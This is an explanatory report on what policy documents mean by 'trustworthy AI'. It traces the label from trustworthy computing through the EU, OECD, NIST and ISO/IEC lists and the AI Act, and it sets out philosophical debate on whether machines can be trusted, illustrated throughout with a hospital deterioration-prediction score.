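# Trustworthy AI in Policy: Validity, Responsibility, Privacy and Explainability under One Label

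## What "trustworthy AI" means and where the label came from

Trustworthy AI is a policy label for artificial intelligence systems that meet a list of requirements. Governments and standards bodies write their own lists, which differ, so two officials can use the label to mean different things. Four requirements appear often. A system should be valid, meaning that evidence shows it fulfils the requirements of a specific use. Identified people or organisations should be responsible for it. It should preserve privacy by limiting what anyone can learn from it about individuals. It should also be explainable, meaning that someone can describe to a given audience how it reaches its outputs. This report calls the set of requirements that a document groups under the label "the bundle".

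Hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate raises four separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The managers who bought it can ask whether the patients it flags are the ones who get worse. The family of a patient who collapsed without warning can ask whether the company that built the software, the hospital that switched it on, or the nurse on duty is responsible. Every patient can ask what the software reveals about them, since its makers used earlier patients' records to build it and it needs the current patient's record to run. A doctor responding to an alert can ask why it went off.

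### The parts of a prediction system

Hospitals already have software of this sort. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for use on hospital wards. The score comes from a model, a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. The inputs are 97 facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and nurses' entries, and the output is a number from 0 to 100.

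An algorithm produced that rule by adjusting the model to fit known outcomes in the training data. These data were the records of 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals, and they showed which patients had gone on to die or need intensive care. A close fit to the training data proves little, because a model can pick up patterns that occur only in those records. The developers therefore also ran the model on test data, which had played no part in the training. The test data covered 1,769,461 past admissions to 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, and then 205,946 new admissions as they happened.

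An error rate is the share of cases that a model gets wrong. An alarm has at least two error rates, since it can miss a deterioration or go off when none follows, and whoever sets the threshold chooses the balance between them. With the threshold at 93, Churpek and colleagues found that 51.8 per cent of the scores from the 24 hours before a deterioration were high enough to raise an alert, but only 9.0 per cent of all high scores came before one. Raising the threshold to 97 increased the share of high scores that came before a deterioration to 14.2 per cent, but reduced the share of pre-deterioration scores that raised an alert to 38.6 per cent.

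Those figures count individual scores, and a ward patient gets dozens of scores in one stay. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports results both per score and per stay for 362,926 stays in the Yale New Haven hospitals. At a threshold of 94, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 52.2 per cent per score. Among stays that included a deterioration, it crossed the threshold at some point before the event in 83.8 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. The paper also compared eCARTv5 with five other scores. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer, beat the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI product and the most widely available tool of its kind. eCARTv5 performed best, but both papers have co-authors from AgileMD, the company behind it.

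A model in use is part of a system that also includes the data feed, the threshold, the screen and the staff. Churpek and colleagues compared the scores that the software produced live during 162,335 hospital stays with scores they calculated afterwards from stored records. The software produced 12 per cent more scores live, and these were slightly higher on average and distinguished between patients slightly less well, perhaps because staff correct and backdate entries. An alert can help only if staff act on it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers a year in which a different tool raised alerts in 2,906 admissions, and staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of them (48.4 per cent). Cardiac arrest was less common in that group than in the rest (1.06 per cent against 2.07 per cent), but staff chose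 which patients to attend to, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Security engineers have long worried about this gap. A textbook chapter, *What Is Security Engineering?*, distinguishes six meanings of "system", from a single component up to the product together with its staff, managers and customers. Vendors and evaluators tend to use the narrow meanings, while businesses tend to use the wide ones. The chapter describes products that were certified because their hardware was secure, but that failed badly when running a particular application.

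### From trusted computing to trustworthy computing

The word "trustworthy" comes from the same field, where it once had a strict meaning. Gollmann (2006) recounts in *Why Trust is Bad for Security* that in the 1980s a trusted component was one that people had to rely on and that could therefore hurt them, while a trustworthy component came with evidence that it would not. *What Is Security Engineering?* illustrates the difference with an imaginary US National Security Agency employee who sells secret keys in an airport toilet and is "trusted but not trustworthy". In this sense, the hospital trusts its prediction software once its nurses rely on the alerts, with or without evidence that the software will not cause harm. Edelson and colleagues worry about such reliance because a tool that misses deteriorating patients may give staff a false sense of security.

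The distinction did not last. Gollmann cites a 2004 glossary from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, in which a definition starts with components one has to trust and ends with the trustworthiness of the whole platform. By then trustworthiness had also come to mean several properties rather than one. The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a study for two US defence agencies, defined a trustworthy networked system as one that does what its users require despite disruption, human error and attack, and does nothing else. Its committee warned that addressing only some aspects of the problem "is not sufficient". It also noted that the market had responded best to qualities customers can easily judge, such as reliability, and less well to security, which is hard to quantify.

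Research funding followed in 2001, when the National Science Foundation's *Trusted Computing (TC)* announcement offered at least $4 million for the first year. It called trustworthiness "holistic and multidimensional", listed security, privacy, safety and reliability among its aspects, and noted that methods for achieving security interact with those for performance, reliability and safety. The foundation's *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation*, issued in 2004 for a successor programme, set the goal of a society in which people can "justifiably rely" on computing systems, wording that retains some of the earlier demand for evidence.

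Industry separately arrived at a similar set of concerns. In November 2001 a Microsoft executive, Mundie (2001), in *Speech Transcript*, told a forum on trusted computing that the company had until recently handled privacy and security independently, product by product. A colleague recalls in Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that Mundie then proposed four areas of focus to Bill Gates: security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates sent a memo to all staff on 15 January 2002. In the text in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he names availability, security and privacy as key aspects of trustworthiness, which he calls "a much broader concept than security". A year later Microsoft (2003) listed the four pillars as security, privacy, reliability and business integrity.

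Business integrity differs from security, privacy and reliability, which are qualities a customer can want from a product. The company's privacy officer explained business integrity as meaning that people must be able to trust the firm's practices as well as its products. So the label already combined qualities of a machine with the conduct of an organisation years before anyone applied it to AI.

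Gates told staff to choose security when they had to decide between a new feature and a security fix. His memo has no such rule for conflicts between the pillars themselves, and Microsoft soon faced one. Customers wanted security patches immediately but also wanted them thoroughly tested, since a careless patch can disrupt other software on the same network. Microsoft chose testing, which delayed the patches. It was also unclear how an outsider could tell whether the programme as a whole was succeeding. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a reply to the memo, observed that progress towards trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on performance goals or feature lists.

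### What changed when software became statistical

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020), a short paper by a computer scientist at Columbia University, extends the label "trustworthy" from computing to AI. To the properties that two decades of work had grouped under that label, it adds a second, longer list for AI, which ends with "others, yet to be identified".

| Where the list appears | Properties |
|---|---|
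| National Science Foundation, 2001 | security, privacy, safety, reliability |
| Gates's memo, 2002, in The Register | availability, security, privacy |
| Microsoft, 2003 | security, privacy, reliability, business integrity |
| Wing, for computing in general | reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability, usability |
| Wing, added for AI | accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability, ethical collection and use of data |

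Privacy is on every list of properties for trustworthy computing. Explainability appears only on the lists for AI, presumably because engineers could in principle read an ordinary program's code, whereas humans can't necessarily read a machine-generated model, as Wing notes. Accountability has a precursor in business integrity. The computing lists already covered whether a system does its job under "reliability", which Wing describes as doing the right thing. For AI, the same requirement appears as accuracy, which is a rate.

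That last change is the most fundamental. For conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a program behaves properly. Wing writes this task as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the program, E is its environment, P is the desired property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". P typically covers every case, such as that the program returns a positive number for all inputs, or that it never freezes under any sequence of events. With a learned model, both M and P become probabilistic, so P might be that alerts are right at a given rate rather than that every alert is right. Whether the model satisfies P also depends on data, so Wing rewrites the task as D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data on which the model has to work, including data that nobody has seen yet.

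In the hospital, D includes next year's patients. A proof need not cover every conceivable population, since a model built for adults on general wards need not work in a children's hospital. But somebody has to decide which populations it should cover, and Wing sees a circularity because the assumptions that describe the unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. Wing suggests ways out, such as checking the description of D with separate statistical tools, but offers them as research problems. The eCARTv5 results give some idea of how much a model's performance depends on D. Churpek and colleagues measured how well the score separates patients who are about to deteriorate from those who are not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.861, 0.872 and 0.807 in the three health systems that supplied the past test records.

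Engineers can verify only properties they can formalise, and some on the longer list, including transparency and ethics, have no formal definition and may never get one. An assessor of the hospital's software would therefore have a measured rate as evidence for one property and a judgement that someone has to argue for as evidence for another.

By the time Wing wrote, the phrase had already entered policy. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) traces it to the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy and the expert group that later wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists an earlier use, at China's Xiangshan conference in November 2017, so the expert group was probably not the first to use the label, though it probably gave the best-known definition. Official lists have multiplied since,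 without more agreement on what "trust" means. In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad points out that the EU AI Act and three other government or UN initiatives all promote trustworthy AI without defining trust, a word that may not suit machines.

### Trustworthy, responsible and ethical

"Responsible AI" and "ethical AI" overlap heavily with "trustworthy AI", and authors who distinguish the labels usually do so by what is being judged. In *Trustworthy AI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) use "trustworthy" mainly for principles about the technology itself, and observe that work on responsible AI also sets principles for the people who use and govern it. Ethical AI, in their account, is a framework of values comprising doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. Under these definitions, someone checking whether the hospital's software is trustworthy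 would examine its scores and alerts, while a check for responsibility would cover what the vendor and the hospital did. An ethics committee might ask whether a score should direct nurses' attention at all.

Few writers keep to this division. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) defines trustworthy AI as the technical approaches and tools for safe, legal and ethical systems, and treats it as one part of responsible AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) also treats trust as part of responsibility, as something a responsible system produces. Liu and colleagues instead see a large overlap.

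Göllner and colleagues came to that view after a structured review of 254 papers from 2020 and 2021. They found that authors often used "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI interchangeably, and that only five papers explicitly set out what "responsible" AI involves. They then compared the terms used to define those three labels and a fourth, "human-centered AI". The terms common to all four, an overlap of 24 per cent, were explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency.

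The figure deserves some caution because it rests on the few papers that offered definitions, only one of which defined "human-centered AI". The search was also limited to papers that mentioned privacy together with ethics, explanation or trust, which made privacy and explainability more likely to appear in every set. Still, if the labels had settled and separate meanings, the search should have found more than five attempts to define one of them. None of the eight shared terms plainly covers whether the system does its job, unless "safety" is read broadly enough to include it, so a hospital could satisfy all eight with software that predicts deterioration no better than the nurses do.

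Gollmann thought of "trust" as a placeholder that keeps a discussion going until more exact words can replace it. AI policy now has more exact words but still groups them under "trust". This leaves three questions. Which requirements does each document include, and how does it define them? Where does meeting one requirement make another harder to meet? How is an assessment affected when someone has to judge the requirements together and report a single result?

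## What policy documents put under the label

Officials can choose from several definitions of trustworthy AI. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an independent expert group defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group published the guidelines in April, after more than 500 comments on a draft. As Ferrario explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the group developed the definition into four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and then into seven requirements. The requirements are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and the governance of data, transparency, fairness (which includes diversity and non-discrimination), the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

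The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own list six weeks later. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, which the members last revised in May 2024. The recommendation has no legal force, but the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024) reports 47 adherents, including the EU.

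The US list, also voluntary, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics. The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, instead define the word "trustworthiness" for all of information technology. Their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022), numbered TS 5723, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" and gives fifteen characteristics as examples. ISO and IEC closed a periodic review of the vocabulary in December 2025, and the 2022 edition is still the published one.

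The table shows where each document deals with validity, responsibility, privacy and explainability, and then with five subjects outside those four.

| | European Commission guidelines | OECD, as revised in 2024 | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Under technical robustness and safety, as accuracy and reliability | No heading; "proper functioning" comes under accountability | Valid and reliable | Absent; accuracy, reliability and quality come closest |
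| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | In the heading on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Explainability | Under transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Absent; transparency comes closest |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe | Safety |
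| Security | Under technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient | Security |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | In the same heading as privacy | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Absent |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Under human rights, and under safety as the power to override | No heading; human intervention comes under safety | No heading; controllability comes closest |
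| Environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Only in the definition of safety | Only in the definition of safety |

Validity, responsibility, privacy and explainability are a summary grouping, and no known official list consists of exactly those four. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, compared the EU, OECD and NIST lists in a table and counted nine characteristics common to all three: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. Validity is not among the nine because they put NIST's "valid and reliable" in the row for reliability and robustness.

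The grouping also leaves out security and fairness, which a hospital would care about. A deterioration score could meet all four requirements and still let an intruder alter the heart rates it receives. It could also work well on average but miss more deteriorations in one ethnic group than in another.

### What the shared headings ask for

The documents agree more on headings than on what a system's makers and users have to do, and they differ most on validity. NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, a quality management standard. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The hospital would therefore need evidence about its own use of the score, such as deciding which patients a nurse sees first. The European Commission's expert group asks for accuracy, reliability and reproducibility,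 but presents them as ways to minimise unintentional harm. The OECD wants systems to "function appropriately" without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. It lists validation as a stage in a system's life but sets no standard of evidence for it. A score that harmed nobody but predicted nothing would fail NIST's test, though it could pass the OECD's, depending on what "appropriately" means.

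ISO/IEC may have left validity off its list because its definition of trustworthiness already has nearly the same form. Replacing "stakeholders' expectations" with "the requirements for an intended use" gives something close to the ISO 9000 definition of validation. The ISO/IEC definition is more open, though, because what counts as trustworthy depends on the stakeholders. If the hospital's managers expect accuracy and its patients expect reasons, the software has to satisfy both groups, and the definition gives no guidance when their expectations conflict.

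The documents also differ on explainability. The EU group wants explanations adapted to whoever receives them. The OECD asks for plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful", which the vendor of an opaque model could cite as a reason not to provide it. NIST distinguishes explainability, which covers how a system reached a decision, from interpretability, which covers why it did and what the output means to the user.

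Policy documents differ in what they group privacy with. The EU group combined it with data governance, which includes the quality and integrity of data. Backdated nursing entries, which are an accuracy problem, therefore fall under the same requirement as a leak of patients' records. The OECD treats privacy as one of the rights and values that AI should respect. Its 2019 heading, which Kennedy-Mayo and Gord reproduce, named only human-centred values and fairness, and the 2024 revision added privacy.

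Accountability, like privacy, appears by name in all four documents, either in a heading or as a listed characteristic, but ISO/IEC gives it two senses. For people and organisations, it relates to a responsibility allocated to them by regulation, agreement or delegation. For systems, it means that an action can be traced to one particular entity. A log showing which nurse dismissed an alert would provide accountability in the system sense, even if the hospital had never decided whose job it was to respond. In 2024 the OECD moved its text on traceability and risk management into its accountability principle, so record-keeping is now part of accountability there.

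### Flat lists, foundations and conditions

The simplest way to arrange requirements is a flat list, in which no item has priority. ISO/IEC lists its fifteen characteristics alphabetically. The EU group's seven requirements are also a flat list, although they rest on a hierarchy of principles. The European Commission describes them as requirements that AI systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy", which suggests that a system has to meet all seven. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord read the guidelines more loosely, saying that the EU group, the OECD and NIST all accept that the importance of each characteristic varies with the setting and that some may have to give way. A flat list prevents anyone from dismissing an item as secondary, but it does not help an assessor decide what to check first.

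In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If the hospital's score can't pick out the patients who will deteriorate, a clear explanation of it only explains noise, and there was no good reason to process the patients' records. But validity isn't the most important characteristic in every case, since a hospital would also have to withdraw an accurate score that exposed its patients' records.

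The same diagram shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical bar beside the other characteristics, which makes it a condition on all of them. NIST observes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that these faults are hard to detect in an opaque one. On this view, transparency matters partly because it lets people gather evidence about the other characteristics. The last of the OECD's five principles, accountability, similarly makes the people who build and run AI answerable for respecting the other four. In the ISO/IEC definition, the word "verifiable" also applies to every expectation.

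How a document arranges its requirements matters when someone has to choose between them. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but the same chapter accepts that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting and that improving one can weaken another. Its examples include trade-offs between interpretability and privacy, and between predictive accuracy and interpretability. It adds that techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. Analysts can measure such trade-offs, but according to NIST their analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks only that whoever decides does so openly and can justify the result.

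The two positions are hard to combine. To apply the weakest-characteristic idea, the hospital would have to know whether its privacy was weaker than its accuracy. NIST offers no common scale for comparing them and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

### From guidelines to legal duties

The EU's seven requirements began as voluntary guidance. The expert group added a checklist and tested it with organisations in the second half of 2019. In July 2020 it published a final version for developers and deployers to use in assessing themselves. The AI Act of 2024 turned many of the seven requirements into law for high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products. Ferrario lists medical devices among the sectors for these products, so a deterioration score sold in the EU could be high-risk. The Act's core duties are in Articles 9 to 15.

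| Requirement in 2019 | Duties in Articles 9 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management; Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: data governance; privacy is mainly a matter for separate data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 11: technical documentation; Article 12: record-keeping; Article 13: information for deployers |
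| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checking data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No article |
| Accountability | No article of its own; Articles 9, 11 and 12 supply processes and records |

Ferrario writes that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems implement all seven of the guidelines' requirements. That seems right for human oversight and robustness, but overstated for societal and environmental well-being. The articles also don't match the guidelines one to one. Ferrario notes that a single article, Article 13, deals with explainability, performance and human oversight. Article 13 also changes who receives the information. The expert group wanted explanations suited to each stakeholder, whereas Article 13 requires the company that built the score to inform the hospital. The patient's family would have to rely on another part of the Act,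 which gives a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions.

The parts of the 2019 guidelines that did not become duties stayed in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered statements at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and create no obligations of their own. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven items but calls them non-binding "principles", a weaker term than the "requirements" of 2019. Recital 165 encourages companies to adopt further requirements from the guidelines voluntarily. For high-risk systems, environmental well-being remains mostly non-binding. Accuracy, by contrast, was a phrase within the expert group's second requirement and is now in the title of a binding article.

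### What governments and researchers have in common

The four documents come from international bodies, an EU expert group and one national agency. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) examined what individual governments had written and whether AI researchers were studying the same topics. They chose ten documents, some binding and some voluntary, from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and marked the passages on trustworthiness by hand. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

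For the research side, the team merged six databases and used a classifier to pick out about 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021. They then searched titles and abstracts for 13 keywords, most of them from NIST's framework, and found 322,209 papers. That is roughly 14 per cent of the total, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that published a companion report. To see what authors meant by the keywords, the team read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each one.

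Accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the least used of the 13 in research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, while reliability appeared in 14,812, more than fifty times as many. Part of the gap comes from counting words. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that about a third of the reliability papers they read were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. If that held for all the reliability papers, removing that third would still leave a ratio of about 36 to 1. The classifier may also have missed work by lawyers and political scientists, since its makers trained it to recognise papers from computer science and machine learning. But the gap also shows in the content of the accountability papers that did turn up, because most of them studied the concept and few proposed a way to achieve it.

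The study can't show how much either group cares about validity. The team left "valid" and "accurate" out of the keyword search as too general, and none of the 19 terms they used to mark up the policy documents covers whether a system does its job. Validity was also missing from the shared terms in Göllner and colleagues' review. Validity is hard to search for because almost every paper about a model reports some measure of accuracy.

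Only 12 per cent of the 322,209 papers used more than one of the keywords in the title or abstract, though authors may discuss a second property in the body of the paper. Governments publish these requirements as a set, but most researchers seem to work on them one at a time, which leaves less evidence about how the requirements affect each other.

Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that definitions differ, but not so much that governments and researchers couldn't align them. That is fair for the general terms, but some differences in their comparison would change what a hospital has to do. Australia's principles list users, creators, legal representatives and the public as audiences for an explanation, which would cover the family of the patient who collapsed. Japan's principles call for explanations "case by case", which leaves open whether the family would receive one. The UK's guidance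 adds that people should be able to discuss a decision with a competent human being. All five governments stress accountability, but only Canada and the UK set out who is accountable when a public body uses AI. In Canada it is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone they designate.

The choice of countries also made agreement more likely. The team selected close allies of the United States that all adhere to the OECD Recommendation, and read only English texts. The selection includes neither China nor any EU member state.

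### Governments can rewrite the list

In May 2024 the OECD's members, including the US, added passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability to their principles. But in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed the US standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice now above the text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In August 2026 the 2023 text was still online, and the notice described a revised version as "in progress".

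The revision could keep all seven of NIST's headings, because none of them names a subject on the White House's list. The chapter that defines the characteristics doesn't mention misinformation or climate change. Fairness is the most vulnerable to cuts, since NIST explains it in terms of "equality and equity" and warns that a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. If the editors cut such passages but kept the heading, "fair" would cover less than it did in 2023. The definitions of validity, accountability, privacy and explainability depend much less on the disputed subjects.

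An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter reported that November. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI page under its new title, and it still lists the risk management framework.

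## Trust and responsibility: do they belong to systems or to people?

"Trustworthy" and "responsible" usually describe people, but policy documents also apply them to machines. Under the EU's 2019 guidelines, both the technology and the people and organisations around it should be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" that year, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Keep trusting!*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote the remark but argue for keeping the term.

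Who is right matters in practice to the hospital. If software can be trustworthy, managers can buy a trustworthy score. If only people can be trustworthy, the label may lead patients and staff to expect from the software something that only the vendor and the hospital can give them.

### The argument from betrayal

People can't always guard the things they care about, and Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), starts from the need to leave them with others. On Baier's account, as Simion and Kelp explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a reliable person simply keeps commitments, while a trustworthy person keeps them out of goodwill towards whoever is counting on them. Betrayal is possible only in the second case. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, builds on this distinction to argue against trustworthy AI:

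1. Trust differs from reliance. A friend who gives away a secret betrays the person who trusted them, but a lift that breaks down only disappoints the people who rely on it.
2. Only someone who can act from goodwill, or who has a commitment and can take the blame for breaking it, can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no goodwill and no such commitments.
4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but can't trust them, and the systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

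In Ryan's most telling example, which comes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and so rely on him, but they have no reason to trust him. If predictable good conduct isn't enough for trust between people, accuracy alone isn't enough reason to trust a prediction score.

Ryan accepts that AI meets several of the usual conditions for trust. People can feel confident in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. Some philosophers think trust requires little more, because they regard it as a rational bet that someone will do what is expected. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust, since it implies that the women can trust their employer.

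On this view, it is a mistake to call AI either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues compare the alleged mistake to giving numbers a colour. The question "Is this score trustworthy?" would therefore have no answer, but the hospital could still ask whether the score is reliable and whether the vendor is trustworthy.

### Can a machine betray anyone?

It is hard to deny that a deterioration score lacks goodwill. Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. The premise that AI lacks goodwill is less secure for the general-purpose agents of 2026, which plan and pursue goals over long tasks. But an agent can pursue a goal without caring about the person who set it, and Ryan requires the trusted party to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on them.

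Simion and Kelp instead attack the link between betrayal and motives. In *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* (2024), they borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. John brings spare sandwiches to work every day, and one day he doesn't. His colleagues may be disappointed, but he hasn't betrayed them, because he never owed them sandwiches. They expected that he would bring some, but they weren't entitled to say that he should. Kelp and Simion think this second kind of expectation, about what ought to happen, separates trust from reliance. People can have such expectations of anything with a function. A heart ought to pump blood, and a car's navigation system ought to give an accurate route. If betrayal requires only a failure to meet such an expectation, an AI system can betray its users.

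Simion and Kelp hold that a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. The designers' plans alone can't set these obligations. If they did, a cancer detector designed so poorly that it misses ordinary tumours would be as trustworthy as a good one, since both work as designed. Functions can also come from a history of success, as the heart's did. Simion and Kelp add that policy lists of trustworthy properties include explainability, for example, without giving a reason. On their account, a property belongs on the list if the system needs it to meet its obligations. For the hospital's score, accuracy plainly qualifies, while explainability may depend on whether doctors need explanations to act on an alert.

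The account's weakness is that a system can have a bad function. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, gives the example of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which might do so perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as someone who promptly carries out a killing for the boss is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral rules apply to the people who decide whether and how to use the system. This position is consistent, but it gives governments little of what they want from the label, because software that picked patients for early discharge purely to save money could be fully trustworthy in this sense.

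Kelp and Simion also appeal to everyday speech. People say that they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's run-down one, and anyone who holds that they are all mistaken needs to explain why. Zanotti and colleagues are more cautious about such evidence. People can equally well say that they trust their bathroom scales or rely on their cardiologist, so usage doesn't show which cases are trust and which are reliance.

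Zanotti and colleagues begin their own defence of the term with its purpose. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. It may match specialists in tests and still do worse on dark skin, give no reasons for its output and leave it unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. "Reliable" doesn't cover these faults, so policy needs a broader word. They propose a separate concept of trust in AI that shares three features with trust between people: it requires reliability, it requires something more than reliability, and it matters because the person trusting is vulnerable. In a footnote, they mention a less demanding option, which is to treat "trustworthy" as a metaphor. Metzinger's objection would then lose most of its force, because nobody would be claiming that software has motives.

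This shows that governments need a word for more than reliability, but not that the word should be "trustworthy". Ryan's practical worry is that this word encourages misplaced trust and draws attention away from the people who build and use a system. The danger is clear in one theory that Zanotti and colleagues describe, which defines trust in medical AI as a doctor's willingness to rely on a system without checking further on its capabilities. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly treats trust as a property of reliance rather than its opposite, and links high trust to savings on monitoring. Those savings make trusting the score attractive, but a ward that has stopped monitoring it may take longer to notice when its performance declines.

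### Trusting the people behind the system

Ryan has no objection to trusting companies or the people in them. Users of the auction site eBay rely on its website to work, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, uses this division to define trustworthy AI, requiring both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. An assessor using that definition would test the hospital's score, then separately examine the conduct of the vendor, the managers and the ward staff.

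Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly even if all the network's people mean well and all its machines work. Suppose nurses on busy wards take fewer measurements from patients who don't speak the local language. The score for those patients is then based on less data, though nobody intends them harm. An assessor who only checked each person and machine separately could miss this.

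It is also uncertain whether trust in an institution is the kind Baier described. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, think it can be more than reliance. A patient may find that a healthcare facility's protocols are complete and up to date, and still not trust it, because they doubt that the staff care about patients or will follow the protocols faithfully. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) argues instead that "trusting" a doctor really means having confidence in her abilities and in the system that awarded her degree and punishes people who break agreements. If so, much of what people call trust in medicine already resembles reliance, and software looks less exceptional than Ryan suggests.

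The answer also depends on who is trusting. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) analysed a collection of mostly academic texts on trust in AI. They distinguished the users of a system from its subjects, who are affected by it without choosing to use it. They also distinguished trust in the technology from trust in the organisation behind it and in wider structures such as laws and oversight bodies. A nurse, as a user, can learn from experience when the score is wrong, but a patient, as a subject, may never hear of the score and so can only trust the hospital and whoever regulates it.

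Research on trustworthy AI has concentrated on the technology. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that technical attributes dominated, even though one might expect the most interest in people and institutions there. They also point out that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a quality of the system and for how people perceive it. A vendor could improve that perception with a better-looking interface without changing the underlying system.

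### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object to how the EU decides that an AI system is trustworthy, setting aside whether anyone can trust a machine. They were writing about the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which banned AI practices with unacceptable risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable, and made providers show compliance before sale. They conclude that the draft equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

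Laux and colleagues object partly to who decides whether a risk is acceptable. This is a value judgement, and the draft AI Act left it mainly to developers, who want to sell the product. The draft defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people about whom a system makes predictions. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) contrasts the draft's reliance on experts with the participatory approach that Laux and colleagues recommend. Their article covers AI in public institutions, where the objection is strongest because citizens often can't refuse the service.

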